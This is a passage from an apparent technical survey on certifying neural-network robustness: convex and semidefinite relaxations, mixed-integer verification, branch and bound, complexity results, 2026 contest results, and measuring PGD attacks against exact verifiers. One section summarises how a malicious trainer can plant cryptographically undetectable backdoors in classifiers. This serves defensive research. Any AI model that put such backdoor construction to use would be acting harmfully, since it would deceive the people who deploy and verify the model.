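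The table gives accuracy on the MNIST test set for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, trained in three ways. "Fast bounds" come from a dual method by Wong and Kolter, and "trained for certification" means that training minimised the same kind of bound. The exact solver, from Tjeng and colleagues, was limited to an hour per image. Where it ran out of time, true robust accuracy is known only to lie in a range.

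| Training and ε | Certified, fast bounds | Certified, best linear program | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% to 79.57% | 79.63% |
| Adversarial (PGD), 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% to 83.75% | 84.14% |
| For certification, 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |
| For certification, 0.3 | 33.15% | 39.83% | 40.15% | 42.71% |

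For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proved 65.63% of the images robust, while the best linear program certified only 38.41%. So at least 27% of the test images are robust, but no method that relaxes each unit separately can certify them. For the networks trained for certification, the linear program came within three percentage points of the exact solver's result.

The other experiment used ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and searched for the largest ε at which each image was robust. PGD gives an upper bound on this ε, and the linear programs give a lower bound. On ordinarily and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the PGD bound was 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. Solving every linear program exactly helped only a little. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 500 units, it raised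 the average certified ε from 0.021 to 0.029, while the PGD bound was 0.129. These ratios may overstate the looseness of the relaxation, since PGD could have missed smaller changes that cause an error, a problem that doesn't affect the comparison with the exact solver.

Salman and colleagues suggest three causes of the looseness: the bounds l and u treat the units of a layer as independent, errors in early layers widen the bounds in later ones, and each unstable unit adds its own error. A method can avoid the limit by addressing any of these, for example by splitting unstable units into cases, which the next section covers.

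### Constraints on several units at once

In network A, the triangles allow unit 2 to be too high while unit 3 stays at zero. Treating the two units together removes most of this error. Their joint contribution to g, 12y₂ − 24y₃, is zero up to x = 0.8, rises to 1.2 at x = 0.9 and returns to zero at x = 1. Two straight lines enclose it from above:

12y₂ − 24y₃ ≤ (12/19)(x + 1) and 12y₂ − 24y₃ ≤ 12(1 − x).

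The lines meet at the peak, where x = 0.9 and both equal 1.2. Adding these inequalities to the linear program lowers the bound for A from 1.32 to 0.24 and the bound for C from 1.02 to −0.06, which certifies C.

Inequalities like these are called cutting planes because they cut impossible combinations from the relaxed set without removing any possible ones. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) extends CROWN to use any cutting plane, and takes the planes from a general solver for integer programs. Combined with branch and bound, the method achieved the best results of its time on several benchmarks.

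A relaxation can also get past the limit while treating each ReLU separately. The triangle relates y only to z, which is usually a weighted sum of many units. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes the sum and the ReLU together, which gives tighter inequalities. Its fast algorithm certified more inputs than the best linear program with triangles could. This would not help with A or C, where each unit depends on only one input, so the triangle is already the tightest description of a single unit.

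Joint constraints can also give loose bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies the tightest possible convex relaxation of a whole layer. This relaxation is exact for a network with one hidden layer, such as A, but can be inexact for deeper networks. The paper gives an example in which the first hidden layer has two units, u₁ and u₂. Some inputs produce the outputs (2, 0) and others produce (0, 2), but none produces the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points must also contain the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every input but 0 at the midpoint. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0, while the true minimum is 1.

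Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem. They also show that a verifier can make the bounds exact by splitting the input set into convex pieces, or by rewriting the network with extra ReLU units that leave its outputs unchanged.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Another approach is to describe the ReLU exactly, using products of variables, and relax the products instead. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replace y = ReLU(z) with three conditions:

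- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y(y − z) = 0

The last condition forces y to equal either 0 or z, and the other two make it the larger of these. To handle the product, the number 1, the inputs and the unit outputs are collected in a vector v, and a matrix P stands for vvᵀ, the table of all products of pairs of entries in v. Every condition is then linear in P. Requiring P to equal vvᵀ exactly would make the problem as hard as before, so the relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw is never negative for any vector w. The result is a semidefinite program, which has no local maxima below the global one and which solvers can maximise reliably.

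P improves on the triangles by linking the units to one another. Suppose two inputs, each in [−1, 1], feed two units, y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2. The linear program gives 3, because under its constraints both units can reach their upper lines at once, while the semidefinite program gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. For random weights with d inputs and m units, the linear bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound grows only like m√d + d√m.

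The semidefinite program is not always tighter. For a single ReLU the triangle is better, as Raghunathan and colleagues point out. On network A the basic semidefinite program gives about 2.95, which is worse than intervals. It treats x² as a separate variable that need only be at most 1, so it can combine x = 0.56 with x² = 1, even though 0.56² is about 0.31. For C it gives about 2.65. A verifier can avoid this looseness by adding the triangle inequalities to the program.

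Raghunathan and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1.

| Network | Certified, linear program | Certified, semidefinite program | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained with PGD, four layers | 0% | 82% | 91% |
| Trained with a bound on its gradient | 3% | 80% | 85% |
| Trained for certification by a linear program | 78% | 80% | 82% |

For the four-layer network, both methods used simple interval bounds for the hidden units, so the linear program could have done better with tighter ones. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with five for the linear program. After the PGD attack, the correct class led by an average of 1.2 on the images the semidefinite program failed to certify and 4.5 on those it certified, so a stronger attack might cause some of the uncertified images to be misclassified.

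The main obstacle to using semidefinite methods is the amount of computation they need. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu et al., 2025) notes that the running time of existing semidefinite methods grows roughly with the cube of the problem's size. It puts their practical limit at about 10,000 units, whereas methods like CROWN can handle millions.

*SDP-CROWN* therefore uses the semidefinite program only to derive better lines for each layer, then propagates those lines as CROWN does. It is designed for l2 perturbations, which limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The allowed images form a ball, which a box fits badly. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

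*SDP-CROWN* works well on networks whose training limits how sharply their outputs can change. On other networks, the layers stretch and rotate the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which the method has to enclose in a larger, untilted one. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape, which raised verified accuracy on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound. These gains are for l2 perturbations, and the l-infinity ball is already a box.

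### Doubly non-negative relaxations

A further constraint makes the semidefinite program much tighter. Each ReLU input z splits into a positive part, ReLU(z), and a negative part, ReLU(z) − z. Both parts are always at least zero, so the product of any two parts is too. A doubly non-negative relaxation requires every entry in the table of products to be at least zero, in addition to the semidefinite condition.

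*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) compared this relaxation with exact solutions on small random networks with two inputs. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, while the ordinary semidefinite bounds grew looser as the networks became wider and deeper. Whether the relaxation stays this tight on larger, trained networks is an open question.

Standard solvers for this relaxation quickly run out of memory. In a scaling test, a direct solver failed on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 units each. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues therefore replace the large matrix P with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This greatly reduces the number of variables, but the new problem can have several local maxima, so the solver may stop at one that is not the highest, as PGD can.

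The relaxation's global maximum is an upper bound on g\*, but a lower local maximum may not be, so a verifier that used it could issue a false certificate. The solver found the global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on network size. To recognise those cases, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues search for multipliers that prove no better solution of the relaxation exists. In their tests, this check never accepted a local optimum that wasn't global. But they ran it by solving another semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete method does not yet scale to larger networks.

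## Deciding the question exactly, and what that costs

The linear program's bound of 1.02 could not certify network C, although C is robust. A complete verifier removes the relaxation's error by treating the off and on phases of each unstable ReLU unit as separate cases, but each additional unstable unit can double the number of cases.

### A binary variable for each unstable unit

Tjeng and colleagues express the question as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z be the input to an unstable ReLU, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let y be its output. They add a variable a that must equal 0 or 1, and require

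- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the constraints force y to equal 0, so the unit is off, and y ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0. If a = 1, they force y to equal z, so the unit is on, and y ≥ 0 then gives z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs of z and y that a ReLU can produce. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the triangle from the previous section.

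Network A has three unstable units, so its binary variables have eight possible settings. Four of these are contradictory. For example, units 1 and 2 can't both be on, because unit 1 is on only if x is at most 0.6 and unit 2 is on only if x is at least 0.8. The other four settings correspond to the network's four linear regions, which are the same in network C.

| Range of x | Units that are on | Maximum of g in A | Maximum of g in C |
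|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | None | −1 | −1.3 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The highest value in each column is the true maximum. A network with 100 unstable units would have about 10^30 settings, so mixed-integer programming solvers use bounds to rule out many at once.

The earliest complete verifiers used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which determine whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*). The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, the leading SMT-based verifier of its time.

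### Branch and bound on the three small networks

Most current verifiers use branch and bound, the method that found the adversarial example in network A in the section on stronger attacks. It produces a proof as follows.

1. Compute an upper bound on g for the whole perturbation set.
2. If the bound is below zero, discard this part of the set.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input where the relaxation reaches its maximum. If g is positive there, stop and report an adversarial example.
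4. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and split the part into two branches, one with the unit off and one with it on.
5. Recompute the ranges of the other units in each branch, and return to line 1 for each.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that keeps the open branches in a queue. An empty queue proves robustness, because the two phases of a unit together cover every input. The search always ends, because once every unit in a branch has a fixed phase, the network is linear there and a linear program gives its exact maximum.

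Network B needs no split because its first bound is −0.2. For network C, suppose the verifier splits unit 3, whose phase changes at x = 0.9. In the "on" branch, x lies between 0.9 and 1 and every unit is stable, so g(x) = 10.7 − 12x, which has a maximum of −0.1 at x = 0.9. In the "off" branch, x is at most 0.9, which lowers the upper end of unit 2's input range from 0.2 to 0.1. The triangle for unit 2 then allows an output of 0.1 at x = 0.9, which is the true value, and the linear program's maximum is also −0.1. Both bounds are below zero, so C is robust.

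This works only because the verifier recomputed the range of unit 2. With the old range, the bound for the "off" branch would remain at 1.02.

In network A, the same split gives a bound of 0.2 in both branches. Each branch reaches this bound at x = 0.9, and one forward pass confirms that this input is an adversarial example.

The number of bounds the verifier has to compute depends on which units it splits. If it splits unit 1 of network C first, it can discard the branch from −1 to 0.6, whose bound is −0.5. But the bound for the branch from 0.6 to 1 is 0.5, so it has to split that branch too, and it computes five bounds instead of three. In a large search, a poor choice near the start adds more work, because the verifier repeats the unnecessary steps in every branch below it.

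### What determines the running time

Stable units don't need to be split. Consistent with this, Tjeng and colleagues found that running time depended more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Their results for MNIST at ε = 0.1 include the following averages per image.

| Network | ReLU units | Unstable units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for certification | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
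| Small convolutional, trained for certification | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the verifier took 39 times as long on the adversarially trained one. It took longest on the smallest network in the table. That network was also harder to verify because the verifier could not rule out any of its nine wrong classes in advance, whereas it could rule out between six and seven for the small convolutional network trained for certification.

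Good bounds can make splitting unnecessary. On the small network trained for certification, the verifier settled the median image without exploring any branches.

Tjeng and colleagues keep the bounds tight by computing fast interval bounds first, then solving linear programs only for units that still look unstable. When they changed the encoding to use a single number M = max(−l, u) for both ends of each range, as several earlier verifiers did, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

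Finding the nearest adversarial example exactly also takes a lot of computation, even for small networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023) tried this in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* for about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, on 18 networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs and some ordinary attacks. The solver still failed to establish the exact distance for 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases.

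### Why no known method is always fast

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Whether an input has an adversarial example is such a question, because the adversarial example is the proof. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

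*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Here, a property is a set of linear constraints on the allowed inputs and the outputs to look for.

A verifier that was always fast could also quickly solve satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. That problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or not q or r". A network can encode it with inputs p, q and r that range over [0, 1], where 1 means true and 0 means false. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(q − p − r) equals 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The expression ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, where p is neither true nor false. One output adds up the units for all the clauses, and another adds up the expressions for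 all the variables. Some input makes both outputs zero exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied.

Marro and Lombardi prove that the problem remains NP-complete when restricted to adversarial examples. The restricted problem is to decide whether a ReLU classifier gives any point within l-infinity distance ε of an input x a different label from x. The theorem assumes that inputs have a fixed number of bits and a minimum spacing, as digital images do. The result also holds for other common distances and for attacks that target a particular wrong class.

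The opposite question, whether the classifier is robust at x, is coNP-complete. If every robust input had a short proof of robustness that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Confirming an adversarial example takes one forward pass, but a proof of robustness may have to cover a very large number of branches.

The annual verification contest includes 100 satisfiability problems encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables. Only 50 of them have a solution. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the tools ACT, NNV and N2v found solutions to all 50 of these. ACT proved that one of the remaining 50 has no solution, while NNV and N2v proved this for none of them. But four other tools solved all 100 problems, so a particular problem isn't necessarily hard just because it belongs to an NP-complete family.

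Approximating the size of the smallest change that causes an error is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for the l1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the smallest l1 distance to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units this factor is about 9. The theorem doesn't directly cover the l-infinity ball.

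Training a robust network is even harder in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust at even one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If a standard conjecture holds, no fast algorithm can solve such problems, even with instant answers to every question in NP. They suggest that this gap in difficulty between attacking and training helps to explain why researchers keep breaking new defences.

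They also show that a defence that acts when the network is in use can reverse the gap, making the attacker's problem harder than the defender's. Their Counter-Attack method runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags the input if the network gives a different label to any point within distance ε. This catches every adversarial example within ε of its original, because the original is one of those points and has a different label. To avoid being flagged, an attacker who is allowed larger changes must find a misclassified input at which the network is robust, and this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. But the defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input, and the method also flags genuine inputs at which the network isn't robust.

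All these theorems describe the worst case. Marro and Lombardi state that they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice. If the usual conjectures hold, the theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they don't predict how long a verifier will take on a particular network.

### Adversarial examples hidden by cryptography

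*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can build a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input but that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one.

The simpler construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer starts with a robust classifier and adds a component that changes the label if it finds a valid signature in tiny details of the input. The key holder can add a signature to any input with a very small change. Anyone else who found an input on which the original and modified classifiers differ would have forged a signature. This construction assumes only that secure signatures exist, but it hides the backdoor only from tests that query the classifier. Someone who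 reads the code or weights might notice the added component.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the full description of the network and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a kind of model whose first layer has random weights that stay fixed during training. The trainer draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard because of its connection to lattice problems. A related construction plants backdoors in ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights, and relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in random data.

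This limits verifiers as well as attacks. A sound verifier can never certify the backdoored model at an input if the perturbation set includes the change that triggers the backdoor. If a fast, sound verifier could certify the clean model there, its answer would distinguish the two models, contrary to the assumption. A fast, sound verifier must therefore almost always fail to certify the clean model too, even if that model is robust. A complete verifier could still decide whether an adversarial example exists, but not quickly.

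The result assumes a trainer who plants the backdoor on purpose. It doesn't imply that ordinary training hides adversarial examples this way, and it doesn't estimate how often PGD misses them in ordinary networks. The stronger form covers only particular models with random features. If a verifier produces a valid certificate, that certificate rules out any such backdoor within the perturbation set.

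### The leading verifiers in 2026

The main track of the 2026 contest had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. They cover image-classifier robustness, aircraft advisories, power grids and database software. The table shows the four highest-scoring tools and SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. "Refuted" means the tool found a valid counterexample. The maximum score was 2,400.

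| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect | Left open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 | 665.3 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds on a graphics processor. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes described in the previous section, and the β for variables that account for the splits. Vibecheck uses similar techniques. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

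Complete verifiers usually run an attack first, because a counterexample makes a proof unnecessary. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN runs an attack, then tries bounds without splitting, and starts branch and bound only if both fail. In the paper's tests on six sets of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 617 problems, 411 of them with proofs that needed branch and bound.

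SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how many counterexamples an initial attack can find. With PGD alone, it found 1,007, or 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. However, 662 of these came from a single benchmark of small text classifiers, on which the two tools found the same number. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 345, about two thirds of α,β-CROWN's 520. The difference was much greater for proofs, where SuperSimple completed 544 and α,β-CROWN completed 1,982.

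The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the larger ones were not consistently harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, though some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. On residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it solved 160 of 200 problems for CIFAR-100 and 177 of 200 for TinyImageNet. On two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, it solved only 123 of 200.

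These shares don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary test set, because the organisers' benchmarks leave out many easy cases. For the vision transformers, the benchmark's designers removed images that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts and images that a simple bound could certify.

A fuller test covered the complete test sets for six networks trained for certification on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images (5%), and on 14% for one network. The contest included 60 images from this test, chosen to overrepresent those that took a long time to verify, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

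The ranking also hides differences between tools. In 2026 nnenum came eleventh, but it solved every problem in two benchmarks. König and colleagues point out that developers tune their tools to the contest's problems in advance, whereas most users run a verifier with its default settings. They compared several verifiers on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. No verifier was best on every problem, and different verifiers often solved different ones. They therefore suggest running several in parallel or choosing one based on the problem's features.

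### Recent gains in splitting and cutting

Davis and colleagues study how a verifier should choose which unit to split. α,β-CROWN's standard rule tries one split for each of several candidate units and compares the resulting bounds. Their lookahead method tries two successive splits, which takes longer, so they use it only for the first few rounds, when a poor choice matters most.

They also tested the method in Marabou, a verifier based on SMT techniques. There, the score for a split depends on how many unstable units become stable in each branch. If a units become stable in one branch and b in the other, the score is

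ab / (a + b + 1).

The formula gives balanced splits higher scores. A split that stabilises five units in each branch scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8. In network C, if we count only the units other than the one being split, unit 2 scores 1/3 and units 1 and 3 score 0. Unit 2 is a good choice because splitting it certifies C at once. But splitting unit 3 does too, despite its score of 0, so the score is only a guide.

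In α,β-CROWN, lookahead reduced the average time by 15% to 24% for proofs that needed branch and bound, but it raised the number of solved problems only from 617 to 619. A verifier that takes 20% less time per branch can examine 25% more branches before the time limit, but splitting every open branch once more would double the number of open branches.

The gains in Marabou were larger on some problems. On one benchmark of 235 problems, it solved 47 instead of 30. A difficult problem from another benchmark took 66 seconds instead of 538, but an easy one took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2 because of the extra work at the start.

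BMiner, a method by Ren and colleagues, saves time by skipping some of the bounds. As a verifier adds splits along one path of the search, the bound usually falls steadily until it drops below zero. BMiner therefore fixes several units at once, then searches backwards for the point where the bound first drops below zero. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, it reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

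A verifier can also discard inputs that an existing bound already proves safe. For network C, CROWN gives g(x) ≤ 0.3 + 0.8x, which is negative for every x below −0.375, so the verifier can remove that part of the range without splitting anything and compute tighter bounds on the rest. α,β-CROWN's developers added a method of this kind, Clip-and-Verify, for the 2025 contest. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, they report that it can reduce problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural network controllers.

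## Measuring an attack against certified bounds

When a complete verifier finishes on an input, we know whether an adversarial example exists, so we can check whether an attack missed one. On four MNIST networks with the same architecture, PGD found adversarial examples for between 57% and 89% of the images that had one. Some of this variation comes from the networks, and some may come from the attack's settings. The test works only on networks that a verifier can handle, which are mostly small or trained to be easy to verify.

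### Sorting the inputs

The attack and the verifier must work on the same inputs with the same perturbation set.

1. Remove every input that the network misclassifies before any attack.
2. Run the attack on the remaining inputs.
3. Run the verifier on the same inputs, including those that the attack broke.
4. Check every altered input that either tool returns. It must lie inside the perturbation set, and the network must misclassify it.
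5. Count the inputs that the attack broke (a), those that only the verifier broke (v), those with a certificate (c) and those still undecided (u).

If no input is undecided, the attack's success share is the number of inputs it broke divided by the number that can be broken, a / (a + v). If some are undecided, anywhere from none to all of them could have an adversarial example, so

a / (a + v + u) ≤ success share ≤ a / (a + v).

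Removing the misclassified inputs matters because the attack did not cause those errors. On one network described below, the error rate under PGD is 39.22%, and the true error rate under attack is 48.98%. PGD's success share is 57%. Dividing the two error rates gives 80% instead, because that ratio also counts the errors the network makes without any attack, which are more than half of the total.

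An attack and a verifier can easily be given different perturbation sets by accident. Many programs rescale pixel values before passing them to the network, which changes the size of the perturbation that a given ε allows. When Gowal and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results with published ones, they learned from the other researchers that a reported ε of 0.03 applied to rescaled images. On the original scale from 0 to 1, it was roughly 2/255, or 0.008. If a verifier searches a larger set than the attack, it will find adversarial examples that the attack was not allowed to use, and the attack will look worse than it is.

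### PGD on eleven networks

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their mixed-integer verifier on eleven combinations of network and ε. For example, the small convolutional network trained for ε = 0.4 misclassified 2,613 of the 10,000 MNIST test images without an attack. PGD found adversarial examples for 1,309 of the others, and the verifier found them for another 976 and certified that the remaining 5,102 had none within ε. No images were undecided, so PGD's success share is 1,309 / 2,285, or 57%.

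For the same architecture trained for ε = 0.1, PGD broke 222 images and missed 27, which gives a share of 89%.

The table shows the formula's results for all eleven cases. "Certification" means that training minimised a bound from the dual of a linear program. Where some images were undecided, the true error and the success share are given as ranges. Each of the four small convolutional networks in the first rows was trained for its own ε.

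| Network and training | ε | Error before attack | Error under PGD | True error | Success share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certification | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certification | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certification | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certification | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |
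| MNIST, large convolutional, certification | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73% to 2.74% | 92% to 93% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certification | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% to 24.19% | 66% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% | 50% to 97% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% to 30.81% | 28% to 72% |
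| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certification | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% to 50.20% | 82% to 85% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certification | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% | 77% to 82% |

The network trained with a semidefinite bound has the widest range. PGD found adversarial examples for 733 images, the verifier found them for 285 more, and 1,645 images were still undecided after 20 minutes each. A second verifier can narrow such a range. Tjeng and colleagues note that the semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues certifies 372 of the undecided images, which raises the lower end from 28% to 32%.

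In these tests, the verifier also found an adversarial example for every image where PGD found one.

These shares describe one version of PGD. Tjeng and colleagues call it a strong first-order attack, and their analysis of its misses used a single random start per image. They give the number of steps and the step size only for the PGD runs in training, so it is hard to tell how many more adversarial examples a longer attack would have found.

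Each share is also less precise when fewer images are breakable. The first row has 249 breakable images, so the standard error of its 89% is about two percentage points. A test on 1,000 images instead of 10,000 would include only about 25, and the standard error would be about six points.

### The risk for an input that survives

A success share of 89% means that the attack broke 89% of the images that can be broken. Someone with a surviving image wants to know what fraction of survivors are vulnerable, which is v / (v + c) if no inputs are undecided. The 89% share does not imply that this fraction is one in nine.

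For the network trained for ε = 0.1, 27 of the 9,589 images that survived the attack, or about 0.3%, still have an adversarial example. This share is low mainly because few of the images have an adversarial example at all. For the network trained for ε = 0.4, the share is 976 out of 6,078, or 16%. For the network trained with a semidefinite bound, it is between 3% and 22%, because the undecided images all survived the attack.

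A good attack can therefore leave a higher risk on a fragile network than a poor attack leaves on a robust one. On the network trained for ε = 0.1, only 2.5% of correctly classified images are breakable, so even an attack that never succeeded would leave a risk of just 2.5%.

### How the verifier affects the measurement

A weak verifier widens the range even if the attack and the network stay the same. Tjeng and colleagues repeated the test on the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1 with two free solvers instead of Gurobi, the commercial solver they normally used.

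| Solver | Average time per image | True error | PGD's success share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 3.52 s | 4.38% | 89% |
| Cbc | 18.92 s | 4.30% to 4.82% | 76% to 92% |
| GLPK | 35.78 s | 3.50% to 7.30% | 41% to 100% |

With GLPK the verifier broke fewer images than PGD did, so its totals don't show that PGD missed anything.

The problem is worse for a verifier that relies only on relaxations and never returns an adversarial example. Then v is zero, so the upper end of the range is always 100%. The lower end can also be far too low. Before the exact result, the best certified upper bound on the error of the network trained for ε = 0.4 was 62.49%, which would have put PGD's share between 36% and 100%. For the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers, the earlier bound gives a range of 44% to 100%, and the true share is 88%.

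A large gap between an attack and a certified bound is therefore weak evidence that the attack performed poorly. On small, ordinarily trained MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues compared several fast bounds with the exact size of the smallest change that causes an error. In the l-infinity distance, the best bound was less than half the true value, so a network that was robust at ε = 0.1 would have been certified only up to about 0.05. The ratios of 1.5 to 5 between PGD and the best linear programs, reported in the section on relaxations, may likewise be due more to loose certificates than to a weak attack.

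### Adversarial examples near the edge of the set

PGD is more likely to miss a vulnerable image when the smallest change that causes an error is close to ε. Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images for the four small convolutional networks by the size of this change, in bins 0.01 wide. PGD almost always succeeded when the change was small, but its success rate fell sharply on all four networks as the change approached ε.

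They explain this by the size of the basins of attraction. If an image has an adversarial example very close to it, adversarial examples are likely to fill more of the perturbation set, and more starting points should lead to one. If the nearest one is almost at distance ε, only starting points in a small part of the set may lead to it.

Network A from the section on running PGD behaves this way. Suppose we keep its formula but let the input range over [−ε, ε]. The nearest adversarial example is at about 0.883, and PGD with very short steps reaches it from any start above 0.8. The table shows the share of random starts that end at an adversarial example.

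| ε | Starts that succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 10% |
| 1.3 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 93% |

Up to ε = 1.3, the peak is the only place with adversarial examples. At ε = 1.5, the left end of the range is also adversarial, with g = 0.05, so runs that end there now succeed. Only starts on the plateau between 0.6 and 0.8 still fail.

PGD's success depends on more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. When Tjeng and colleagues compared images for which this distance was the same on different networks, PGD did better on the networks trained for smaller ε, as long as the distance was well below the ε in question. They also point out that someone could exploit this pattern by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just under ε, so that it looks robust to PGD but isn't. Zhou and colleagues later planted their hidden adversarial examples at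 almost exactly this distance.

### The "eight" that became a "two"

In the example from the section on running PGD, the attack failed on a handwritten eight, but a mixed-integer solver found a change that made the network classify it as a two. Gowal and colleagues had trained this network with interval bounds for ε = 0.1, the same value they tested.

To see what had gone wrong, they plotted the loss on the plane through the original image, PGD's best attempt and the solver's adversarial example. They saw two problems.

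The adversarial examples occupied only a corner of the allowed region in this plane. If PGD's steps stay too long, the input can jump back and forth between the edges of the region without landing in that corner, much as it alternated between 0.85 and 0.95 in network A.

The gradient was also misleading over a large part of the region, where it pointed towards PGD's endpoint instead of the corner with the adversarial examples. Shorter steps would not fix this, because a run that starts in that part would follow the gradient more accurately to the same endpoint.

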